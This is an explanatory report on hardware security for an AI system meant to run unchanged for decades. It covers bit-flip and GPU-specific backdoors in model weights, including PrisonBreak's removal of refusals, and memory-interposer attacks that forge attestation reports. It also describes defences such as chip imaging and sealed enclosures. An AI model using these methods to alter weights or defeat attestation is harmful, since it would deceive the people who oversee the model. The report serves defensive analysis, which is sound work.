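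Möller and colleagues tested three image classifiers on GPUs from NVIDIA's Turing, Ampere and Hopper generations. The attack succeeded at least about 94% of the time for every pair of devices, except one pair that computed identically for one of the models. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. They could also make a model give wrong answers on one type of GPU and right answers on all the others, with success rates from 64% to 99%.

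An enforcer's machines wear out, so someone who handled its weights before it went into service could plant an error that appears only on the replacement machines. The weights would still match the founding copy, and every chip would be genuine.

An attacker targeting a GPU that nobody has designed yet would need luck, though, because Möller and colleagues had to run their variants on the target GPU. Creating the near-tie alone, without the search, made the devices disagree in 56% of runs with one of the models, so an attacker could gamble on an unknown future chip. The attack also covers very few cases. It worked more than half the time with up to four chosen pictures in one model and became ineffective with more. Large changes to a picture also broke it. An attacker might use it to change the ruling on one carefully prepared document, but it is poorly suited to changing a general policy.

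A single step of further training removed the backdoor in at least 94% of cases. Most owners could do this cheaply, but an enforcer's operators would have a reason to avoid it, because any training alters the weights they are supposed to keep constant.

### Why one bit can matter so much

Computers often store a weight as 16 bits. In the format called FP16, one bit gives the sign *s*, five give an exponent *e*, and ten give a fraction *f*. For ordinary values, the weight is

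(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + f/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has *s* = 0, *e* = 14 and *f* = 0. The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.500488 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 32,768 |

The last of these adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. In a layer whose other weights lie between −1 and 1, that one weight will dominate almost every sum it enters. In BF16, a format common in AI accelerators, the exponent has eight bits, and the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Weights stored as 8-bit integers are safer because no flip can take them outside the range from −128 to 127.

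A number that large often crashes the program, so an attacker may prefer a less conspicuous change. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) considered only bit flips that keep a weight within the normal range of its layer. They ranked these flips by multiplying the size of the change by the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to that weight. They tested seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters in BF16 and found a single flip in each that cut accuracy to 0% on a four-choice exam and on a test of classifying text as positive or negative. The search took about 18 minutes for the largest model.

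Guessing would have scored 25% and 50% on those tests, so a score of zero suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers. Their owner would soon notice.

### Flipping bits in real memory

The usual way to flip bits without physical access to the machine is Rowhammer, in which the attacker runs a program on the target computer that reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that cells in neighboring rows lose their charge. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar's GPUHammer attack showed that this also works on GPU memory. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce an effective flip. GPUHammer targeted GDDR6 memory, and the result may not carry over to the largest AI accelerators, which use high-bandwidth memory.

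Rowhammer depends on which memory cells happen to be weak. A trojan like the one in *Evil from Within* avoids this limitation because it can substitute exact values every time the model runs. Studies of bit flips therefore help a trojan designer even when their Rowhammer attacks are impractical, by showing how few weights the trojan would have to store.

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claims about single bit flips. It reports that flipping one bit in a model file can cause factual errors, weaken reasoning or make the model produce harmful text, including a statement that humans should be exterminated. But the models with "harmful" flips averaged 5.2% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for models with random flips. This suggests that the harmful flips broke the models, so an alarming sentence in their output is weak evidence of a coherent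 new aim.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, came closer to a selective change. They tried to make three language models, with 8 or 14 billion parameters, give chosen false answers when asked who the first US president was and which mountain is the highest. Their software searched for bit flips that made the false answer more likely and penalized those that hurt performance on unrelated questions. Between 3 and 14 flips were enough to make a model give answers such as John Adams and Mount Chimborazo.

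The attack had larger side effects than the word "targeted" suggests. Guo and colleagues also ran PrisonBreak, an earlier attack that uses bit flips to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In 8-bit form, Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 61% of a set of trivia questions correctly after PrisonBreak but only 36% after the attack with false answers, so it had evidently lost a good deal of other knowledge. Making one of the other models give less plausible answers, with "Sakiko" as the first president and "Mount Anon" as the highest mountain, took 32 flips instead of 4, and the model's trivia score fell from 48% to 32%.

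While preparing a Rowhammer attack on a computer with DDR3 memory, an old type, Guo and colleagues found about 5.5 million bits that they could flip. They also tested a DDR4 module. Neither is the kind of memory that sits beside a modern accelerator.

### Checking a running model

As a defense, Tahmasivand and colleagues feed the model a fixed text of about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and record the exact numbers its last layer outputs. Later they run the same text again, and if any number differs, they know something has changed.

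The researchers made 500,000 random single-bit flips in each of ten language models. The check caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of them, depending on the model, and slowed the models by 1% to 7.7%. Most of the flips it missed were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on the model's predictions. The check also caught every PrisonBreak attack they tried on a model with 3 billion parameters.

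A similar check would probably catch the trojan in *Evil from Within*, which replaces weights whether or not the patch is present. It would miss a counter that had not yet reached its limit and any tampering already active when the operators recorded the reference numbers.

New hardware makes this last problem worse. Genuine GPUs can round differently, so numbers recorded on the old machines may not match those from their replacements. Similarly, an old golden chip can't be used to check a new design. The operators would have to either record a new reference just when a tampered chip might be arriving, or allow small differences and miss small changes caused by tampering.

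### Tampering with the machine around the chip

The rest of the server may be easier to attack. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) summarizes an October 2026 report on this by the security firm Eclypsium. According to the report, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and other devices all affect a model while it runs, and an attacker could use any of them to bias its results. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. In one of Eclypsium's examples, a small change to a running model makes it more likely to write code with weak security checks.

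Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware and hardware against tampering, so it benefits if customers find this worrying. The example is also hypothetical, not a measured attack, but the basic argument is sound. Someone who controls the host can load a completely retrained model, or edit the questions going in and the answers coming out, without having to fit the change into 30 weights or 14 bits. This is a much more practical way to redirect a large model than altering its arithmetic. It also leaves more for a defender to find, such as a changed file or an unfamiliar program, and attestation is meant to catch some of these changes.

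### From wrong answers to different judgments

Researchers have shown that small hardware-level changes can ruin a model and that a trojan on a real accelerator can make an image classifier give one chosen wrong label when triggered. In language models, they have produced two chosen false answers, but doing so noticeably damaged the rest of the model's knowledge. None of these experiments gave a large model a lasting new policy, such as leniency toward one faction in every case that involves it, while leaving the model's other judgments intact.

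Such a policy differs from a false answer in how broadly the error must apply, as well as in size. Guo and colleagues deliberately kept similar questions unaffected, so that only the chosen ones went wrong. To bias a judge, however, an attacker needs the error to carry over to cases the attacker has never seen, in wording nobody can predict, without spreading beyond the intended kind of case. Retraining can produce such changes, but it usually alters a great many weights.

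The main uncertainty is how many weights an attacker would have to change to give a model new loyalties. If it were one in 10,000, a trojan targeting a model with 100 billion parameters would need 10 million replacement weights. These would take up 20 megabytes in a 16-bit format, which would be very hard to hide on a chip. But the number might be far smaller. PrisonBreak can remove a model's refusals with fewer than 25 bit flips. That is a broad change in behavior, although it only disables something the model had learned. If an AI enforcer's weights stayed fixed for decades, attackers would have a long time to search for an equally small change that would install new loyalties.

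## Trials of methods for finding a trojan

Defenders can look for a trojan by analyzing the chip's design, feeding the chip inputs meant to trigger the trojan, comparing side channels such as power use, or opening the chip and photographing it. Researchers have tried all four methods, mostly on trojans that they or their colleagues had planted. These may be easier to find than a trojan from an attacker who has read their papers.

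| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design analysis | The engineers' code or the netlist | Anything a foundry adds later | Yes, it needs no chip |
| Test inputs | A working chip and usually its netlist | Triggers that need a secret value or a long wait | Yes |
| Side-channel comparison | Measurements from golden chips | Trojans smaller than the normal variation between chips | Yes |
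| Physical imaging | The layout and an electron microscope | Look-alike cells and altered dopants | No |

### Analyzing the design

In formal verification, an engineer writes a rule, for example that a program without administrator rights can never read the operating system's memory, and software tries to prove that the rule holds for every possible input. A successful proof rules out a violation with a 64-bit trigger as well as one with a common trigger, because the software reasons about all inputs together rather than trying each one.

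Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) point out in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* that proofs take a great deal of computation on large designs and miss any trojan that breaks none of the written rules. They add that when a proof fails, engineers may still have to search a large part of the circuit for the cause.

Software can also look for wires that are hard to control, since attackers tend to build triggers from them. A system called SCOAP scores how hard it is to set each wire to 0 or 1. The chip's inputs score 1 for either value. For an AND gate, the score for getting a 1 is the sum of its inputs' scores for 1, plus one. The score for getting a 0 is the lowest of its inputs' scores for 0, plus one. An AND gate connected to eight of the chip's inputs therefore scores 9 for a 1 and 2 for a 0. If eight such gates feed another AND gate, that gate scores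 73 for a 1 and 3 for a 0. A large gap between a wire's two scores is a reason to look more closely, but legitimate circuits that handle rare errors can have one too.

Many recent detectors use machine learning to recognize trojans from the gates around each wire. In *SALTY*, Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025) tested one on 16 circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of designs with planted trojans. They trained it without any circuits from the same family as the one being tested, a precaution several earlier studies had skipped. On average, the detector correctly labeled 98.47% of the trojan wires and 98.14% of the ordinary ones.

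The share of trojan wires the model found depended heavily on how much of the surrounding circuit it analyzed. It found 98.47% with this setting at 7, but only 70.45% at 5 and 90.71% at 10. Someone checking an unfamiliar design would have no sure way to know the best setting.

False alarms would be a bigger problem on a real chip. Half of the 16 circuits are versions of one small serial port. The detector did better at recognizing ordinary wires in the other eight, where it correctly identified an average of 99.94% of them. Even at that rate, it would raise about 6,000 false alarms on a chip with 10 million wires. If the trojan had 20 wires, engineers would have to check roughly 300 ordinary wires for each trojan wire.

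The public circuits have at most tens of thousands of gates, while a modern chip can have 100 million. Popryho and colleagues therefore wrote software that plants trojan-like circuits in larger designs. It uses SCOAP to find hard-to-control places, inserts a trigger and payload from a set of templates, and checks that the design still works normally while the trigger is off. They generated seven designs, the largest with 1.78 million nodes (mostly wires) and 9.68 million connections. Representative detectors that treat the circuit as a graph, as SALTY does, failed to find these trojans.

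Size is a likely reason, because a detector may divide a large design into pieces to save memory, and the cuts can separate a trigger from its payload. However, the new designs differ from the public ones in more than size, because the software also tends to hide trojans where it predicts they will be hard to detect. An attacker would look for good hiding places too, so the new designs are a more realistic test than the public circuits.

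### Test inputs meant to wake a trojan

Random tests rarely set off a well-designed trigger, so researchers look for inputs that make rare events more common. An early method, MERO (2009), searches for inputs that put each rarely active wire into its rare state many times. This makes the wires in a trigger more likely to be in their rare states at the same time.

Suppose a trigger needs four independent wires to be active at once, and each is active in one random test out of a thousand. In 10,000 tests, the expected number of times that all four coincide is

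10,000 × 0.001⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

If better inputs make each wire active in one test out of ten, 10,000 tests will activate a trojan with a four-wire trigger an average of 10,000 × 0.1⁴ = 1 time, so the tester has a reasonable chance of activating it. But if the trigger has eight wires, the same tests will activate it an average of only 0.0001 times.

MERO also needs the netlist, which the buyer of a finished processor doesn't have. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, avoid this problem by studying a different processor, the open-source mor1kx Cappuccino. They ran ordinary programs on a simulation of it and recorded which signals rarely changed. They traced these signals back to the instructions that affect them, and a language model described the conditions as events, such as a memory error that occurs while the processor is still looking up an address. The model then wrote programs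 to cause the events and revised any that failed. This produced about 500 programs for 368 events.

Hasan and colleagues tried these programs on two other open-source processors, which they treated as black boxes. The Marocchino has the same instruction set as the first processor but a different internal design, while the PicoRV32 is similar only in design philosophy. On both, the programs achieved more than 80% trigger coverage for the rarest 5% of events. This is a good result without the netlist, especially on the PicoRV32.

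Coverage measures only how many possible triggers the tests reach, and a tester who sets off a trojan still has to notice its payload. The tester will probably notice if the processor stops or gives a wrong answer. If the trojan leaks a key through its power use or turns off memory protection, the test may appear to pass. The method also assumes that the trigger uses a rare event in the processor's normal operation, but King and colleagues' trojan waits for a secret sequence of bytes, which nobody could discover by studying a different processor.

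### Side channels and the golden-chip problem

In 2007, Agrawal and colleagues proposed IC (integrated circuit, or chip) fingerprinting, a way to look for the extra power that even a dormant trojan uses. The tester measures a few chips while they process fixed inputs, then takes them apart to confirm that they are golden, or free of trojans. The tester can then compare the rest of the batch with those measurements.

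Suppose the power use of unaltered chips has a standard deviation of 2%, and a trojan adds 0.05%, the same proportion that King and colleagues' smaller trojan added to their processor's gate count. The trojan would shift a chip's power use by only a fortieth of a standard deviation, so normal variation would easily hide it. Repeating the measurement reduces instrument error but not the variation between chips.

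Testers can improve their chances of finding a trojan by exercising one small part of the chip at a time, so that a trojan there accounts for more of the activity. But Hasan and colleagues note that choosing inputs that would make a possible trojan switch usually requires access to the design. Popryho and colleagues write that the measurements are too coarse to show which gates caused an unusual reading, so a tester who finds an odd chip may not be able to explain it.

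The comparison also depends on how well the golden chips were inspected. If the foundry altered the whole batch and the inspectors missed the change, the reference measurements will include the trojan's power use, and every altered chip will match them. If the foundry altered only a few chips, the golden chips are probably genuine, and the comparison could reveal the altered ones.

Some researchers avoid the need for golden chips by grouping chips by power use and looking for outliers. This can work when only a few chips contain a trojan, but it finds nothing if all of them contain the same one. Another method that needs no golden chip is to run chips from different makers side by side and compare their outputs.

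### A blind search of four chips

Imaging can find a trojan without activating it or isolating its share of the chip's power use. In the most informative trial, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues assumed that the designers were honest and that an attacker could tamper with the chip only during manufacture or transport. The inspectors could therefore use the designers' layout as the reference instead of a golden chip.

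Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed several chips for his doctorate and had both the finished chips and their layout files. The team used four of the chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes. Nobody could insert trojans into the finished chips, so Moos changed the layout files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. For example, replacing a logic cell with filler in the file made it look as though someone had added a logic cell to the chip.

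Moos made ten such changes at random positions on each chip, four imitating added cells and six imitating replaced ones. The 40 changes were spread over 3.41 million cells, and the inspectors did not know exactly what to look for or where.

The inspectors milled and etched away silicon from the back of each chip, then took several thousand images of the lowest layers with an electron microscope. Software joined the images, aligned them with the layout and cut out each cell. It searched for added cells by looking for vias (vertical connections, which appear as bright dots) where the layout had only filler, and for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference cell of the same type from the chip.

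| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Area imaged (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

In total, Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about 14 per change found. The 28-nanometer chip had 51 per change found. That is still manageable, because a person can compare a few hundred pairs of pictures by eye. Dust or debris affected 161 cells, and on the smallest chip a single hair could hide a whole row. The researchers thought that a clean room, a better microscope and machine learning could help find the three changes they missed.

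The images covered small areas. At the speed achieved on the 28-nanometer chip, one microscope would take nearly 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years, to image an 800-square-millimeter die, about the size of a large AI accelerator. A microscope built for imaging chips should be faster, but a modern accelerator has much smaller features, which need more detailed images. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a chip with 100 million cells would produce about 25,000 false alarms.

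Moos's changes may also have been easier to find than a real attacker's, because he chose positions at random, while an attacker could look for a swap that barely alters the chip's appearance. The method might miss changes made only to the wiring above the cells, because the images show the cells but not that wiring.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same images in 2026 to find out whether poor image quality was really to blame. Their software compares the positions of vias rather than whole pictures. For each type of cell, it aligns 50 examples and keeps the vias that appear in most of them, which removes dust and other defects that affect only a few. It then scores the similarity of two cell types as

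matching vias / all vias in the combined pattern.

For example, if 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75, and identical patterns score 1. When checking a chip, the software flags any cell that fits another type's pattern better than its own.

This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first search had missed. It cut false alarms for replaced cells from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometer chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometer chip, but they rose from 11 to 16 on the 40-nanometer chip. On the 65-nanometer chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. This second trial was not blind, because Moos was one of the researchers and the misses from the first trial were public.

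Dorschel and colleagues then tried the substitutions that a careful attacker would choose. They took the most similar pairs of cell types and checked every cell of one type as if it should be the other. On the 28-nanometer chip, the software did very badly on the five pairs with identical via patterns but was much more reliable from the sixth pair onward. It also could not reliably tell apart the identical pairs on the 90- and 40-nanometer chips.

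Sharper images of the same layer won't solve this, because the vias are in the same places. Inspectors could remove layers from the front to expose the lowest wiring, but this would help only with pairs whose lowest wiring differs. Imaging the dopants could distinguish some of the other pairs, but it would be expensive for a whole chip.

The researchers expect smaller features to bring more look-alikes, partly because cells of the same width but different functions had an average similarity score of 0.5 in the 28-nanometer library, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older ones. However, Dorschel and colleagues cite an earlier study of a 55-nanometer library that found no identical patterns, so the problem depends on the library. Designers who can choose their library could test it before they begin, without opening a chip if they have the library's detailed drawings.

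In September 2026, Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *Chips unter Kontrolle?* described a team at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy that was opening chips to find ways of detecting tampering. Methods that leave the chip intact have serious limits for now. Dorschel and colleagues note that high-resolution X-ray imaging requires a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and that infrared imaging shows less detail.

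### How many chips to open

Since detailed imaging destroys the chip, a buyer can inspect only a sample. If K chips in a batch of N are altered and the buyer opens n at random, the chance of opening at least one altered chip is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a batch of 10,000 chips, this gives:

| Altered chips | Open 100 | Open 300 | Open 1,000 |
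|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table assumes that inspectors always recognize an altered chip when they open one. If they recognize it only 70% of the time, the chance of discovering a change to 100 chips by opening 100 falls from 64% to about 50%. If the whole batch was altered, occasional mistakes hardly matter, because the inspectors have a hundred chances to notice the change. But if the foundry swapped in an exact look-alike, they will probably miss it on every chip they open.

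At 36 hours per chip, imaging even the smallest sample in the table, 100 chips, would take 150 days on one microscope, and these chips have only about one square millimeter each to examine. A buyer might do better to open and inspect a few chips carefully and use those chips' power measurements to check the rest. Careful inspection is best at finding a change to the whole batch, and the power measurements give the buyer at least some chance of finding a change to only a few chips.

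Sampling offers the least protection against an attacker who knows where a particular chip is going. That attacker needs to alter only one chip, and can swap it in after the buyer has taken the sample. Repairs are even harder to check by sampling. If a technician brings a single replacement accelerator, the owner can open it to look for a trojan, but will then need another accelerator to install.

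## Tests of hardware attestation and sealed enclosures against physical access

An owner who can't open a replacement chip to look for a trojan can request a signed attestation report from it, but such reports can be forged. In 2025, researchers forged them after attaching less than $1,000 worth of equipment to a server. Attestation otherwise seems well suited to a machine whose parts arrive one at a time over many years, because it leaves the chip intact and works over a network. Cloud customers already use it to check computers they will never see.

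### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Attestation relies on digital signatures. The signer creates a signature with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular chip or company.

NVIDIA publishes few details of its system, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the H100 accelerator from patents, public code and intercepted communications. In outline, it works like this:

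1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, permanent boot code checks the signature on the firmware before running it.
3. The chip computes hashes of the firmware, which are short fingerprints that change if the firmware changes. It combines them with the fused secret to make an attestation key, and uses its identity key to certify the new one.
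4. The verifier, a program that checks the chip, follows the certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a corrupted driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate is no longer valid.
5. The chip sends a report of 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting, and signs it with the attestation key.
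6. The verifier downloads the expected hashes from NVIDIA and compares them. A single mismatch is enough to reject the chip.

The GPU also needs a main processor from Intel or AMD that runs the owner's software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor encrypts this area's memory and produces its own signed report, which contains hashes of the software inside. The GPU's verifier runs there too, so a distant party needs the processor's report to know that the verifier is genuine. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), Intel's version of this report has a 64-byte field that often holds a random number from the distant party, which prevents an attacker from answering with an old report.

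In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that confidential computing slowed well-configured language models by about 1% to 3% and training on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

### Who has to be honest

A valid report is good evidence only if several other things are true, and different people are in a position to make them false:

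| Assumption | Who could make it false |
|---|---|
| Nobody else has a copy of the chip's secret key | The maker, or whoever loads the keys |
| The permanent boot code has no hidden way around its checks | The maker |
| The expected hashes belong to harmless firmware | The maker |
| The revocation service gives correct answers | The maker |
| Nobody has attached a probe to the memory | Whoever has the machine |
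| The machine is where its operator claims it is | Whoever has the machine |

Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's design accounts for an attacker who may control the host's operating system and management controller and tap the connection between the processor and the GPU. It doesn't cover someone who opens the GPU's package to probe the memory inside, which would be difficult and could easily destroy the chip. It also can't stop someone who controls the host from shutting the system down.

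Gu and colleagues also found a weakness within those limits. NVIDIA encrypts the commands that go to the GPU's control processor but not the data that tracks their order. Someone who controls the host could change that data to repeat, reorder or skip commands. The researchers reported the weakness to NVIDIA. They could not assess some other parts of the system because NVIDIA keeps the software closed.

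### A circuit between the processor and its memory

Main memory sits outside the processor, on modules that a technician can pull out by hand. The processor encrypts what it writes there, and in current server chips the result depends on only three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. An eavesdropper without the key can still recognize repeated values and gradually build a dictionary of what they mean. Older Intel chips for personal computers prevented this by adding a value that changed with every write. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, Intel dropped this value on servers to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

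Researchers published three attacks in 2025 that exploit the repetition. Each uses an interposer between a memory module and its slot:

| Attack | Memory type | Protections affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | A key for signing false reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly NVIDIA Confidential Computing | Intel attestation keys, and a signing key from a program under AMD's protection |

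WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Battering RAM interferes with that traffic by using an interposer to make several addresses point to the same memory location, which lets an attacker reach protected data through an address that should point elsewhere.

The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article on a forum for Ethereum researchers. The team used a forged attestation report to join a blockchain's test network, which then sent them the secret seed it is supposed to share only with trusted machines.

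TEE.fail applied the same approach to newer servers at a similar cost. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and secondhand equipment, whereas an earlier study had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They also had to modify the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the one memory channel they could observe. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes. A technician replacing a faulty memory module could install the interposer, but would still need control of the operating system or help from someone who has it.

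Chuang and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. Once they could forge the Intel report, they presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from theirs. They could then run AI software with no protection while passing both checks. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on attestation to confirm which model is running, because a forger could report the hashes of the approved software while running something else, without altering any accelerators.

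The damage to AMD's system was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key from software inside a protected virtual machine, despite a new feature meant to hide ciphertext from the host. Sakurai notes that Intel's attestation keys are exposed because they pass through main memory.

### How the vendors replied

Intel repeated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no fix, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* does so for the technique that Battering RAM uses. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't correct the encryption in existing processors with an update.

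AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for another attack that needed physical access and fell outside the threat model. AMD may have fixed this one because a firmware flaw is much easier to fix than an encryption circuit.

The vendors' position is reasonable, since they designed these systems for data centers with guards and locked doors. But many customers bought them so that they wouldn't have to trust the operator. The overseers of an AI enforcer would be in the same position as those customers if they used attestation to check on its maintenance staff, who are allowed through the locked doors.

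New chips can use better encryption. According to ServeTheHome, AMD described a Versal chip with rolling counters in its memory encryption at the 2026 Hot Chips conference, and listed tapped memory connections and swapped accelerator cards among the threats it plans for. Versal is a line of reconfigurable chips, so this does not protect servers already in use.

### Proving where the machine is

If a processor can't withstand physical attacks, a verifier can still ask for evidence that it is in a well-guarded building. Ordinary attestation reports don't include a location, so Rezabek and colleagues proposed adding a second report from a trusted platform module, a security component that records what a machine loads as it starts. The cloud company certifies the module, and the verifier checks that the two reports contain matching hashes of the startup software. This check is meant to prevent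 an attacker from combining reports from different machines.

A version of the method was tested on Google Cloud with Intel processors. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which doesn't record enough of what happens after startup. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, an independent group, takes a more laborious approach. Its members confirm where individual processors are, sometimes by visiting, and vote on adding them to a shared register.

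Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler. Every processor of the relevant types has a unique identifier, which is already in the maker's certificates or the attestation report. The organization that runs the machines signs a certificate for each identifier, and the verifier checks that the reported identifier is on the organization's list. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests with Intel processors. It also works with AMD's format and, in emulation, with Arm's.

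Both proposals would make it harder to pass off a machine in someone's garage as one in a data center, but they don't help if the attacker works in the data center. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose more from a scandal than it could gain from tampering, which is plausible for a business with thousands of customers but much less so for a regime's own facility. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who gain access through poor management or a compromised supply chain. If a technician extracted the attestation key from a listed processor, forged reports would carry an approved identifier until somebody noticed and revoked it.

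Repairs create another opening because a replacement processor has a new identifier, which someone has to add to the list. Whoever holds the organization's signing key can approve a machine that the overseers have never seen.

### Sealing the machine

Another approach is to make tampering destroy the secrets the attacker wants. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a design called flexHEG, originally intended to let rival states check each other's use of AI. It puts the accelerator, all its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor, in a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors everything that enters or leaves the accelerator, and it can sign statements about the work or block work that breaks a set of rules. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the signing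 key. It could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses.

With the memory inside the seal, an attacker would have to open the enclosure to slip an interposer under a module. But flexHEG is still a proposal, so nobody has tried attacking a real device. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that strong physical security could take several years and that early versions may have to compromise on it. AI hardware is particularly hard to seal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that cooling and high-speed connections have to pass through the enclosure, and each opening is a possible point of attack.

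The sensors also need power when the machine is unplugged, for example in a warehouse or on a truck. A battery can supply it but will eventually run down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests computing the key from physical measurements of the enclosure. Drilling a hole would change the measurements, and the device could no longer reproduce the key. Heat and age could also change them over decades, so the designers would have to allow for those changes and still detect a small hole.

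A sealed enclosure would make some attacks easier, because anyone who wanted to stop an AI enforcer could trigger its sensors on purpose. Technicians would trigger the sensors too if they tried to replace a faulty part inside, so they would have to swap the whole unit. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that devices could stop running unless they receive a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This would keep their security current, but the people who sign the updates could shut down the whole fleet by not signing the next one.

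An attacker can sometimes learn a chip's secrets through the back of its silicon. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026), a notice about an attack on its older reconfigurable chips, recommends enclosures and coatings that block access from that side. AMD's new Versal TR chips, announced on November 12, 2026, have a smaller kind of seal, a second die with sensors bonded across the whole back, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. If someone tampers with the second die or removes it, the chip won't start.

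AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028, so outside researchers have not yet tried to break the shield on the back of the silicon. The announcement covers three reconfigurable chips but no server processors or large AI accelerators. The shield also doesn't protect the wires to external memory, where the 2025 attacks took place.

### Keys that have to last for decades

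A signature is secure only while nobody can work out the private key from the public one. That depends on a mathematical problem staying hard, and a better method or a new kind of computer can make it easy. Private keys can also leak, and the chance that someone steals one grows every year.

Suppose a signature system has a 1% chance of failing each year, for whatever reason. The chance that it fails at least once in 60 years is

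1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%.

At 2% a year, it is about 70%. Nobody knows the real rate, but even a system that seems very safe from year to year may not last as long as the regime that relies on it.

Chips are especially vulnerable to a break in their signature method because their makers build the identity key and the first signature check into the silicon. A website can replace its key in an afternoon, but the owner of an accelerator with a broken fused key may have to replace the accelerator. Until then, anyone who has seen the chip's certificate could calculate its private key and sign in its name. Old attestation reports would also become unreliable, since a forger could produce one with any date. Operators could preserve them by signing the archive again with a newer method, provided they learned of the weakness before a forger did.

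The digital signatures that hardware attestation relies on might not be secure. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and existed before the companies found them. The companies told the US government and say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public. They have not disclosed their methods or named the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether attestation is affected. A less scrupulous discoverer could have kept the flaws secret and forged signatures that everyone else still trusted.

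The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that NIST chose to resist quantum computers and that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Eight large technology companies backed the US government's call for a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), published three days earlier.

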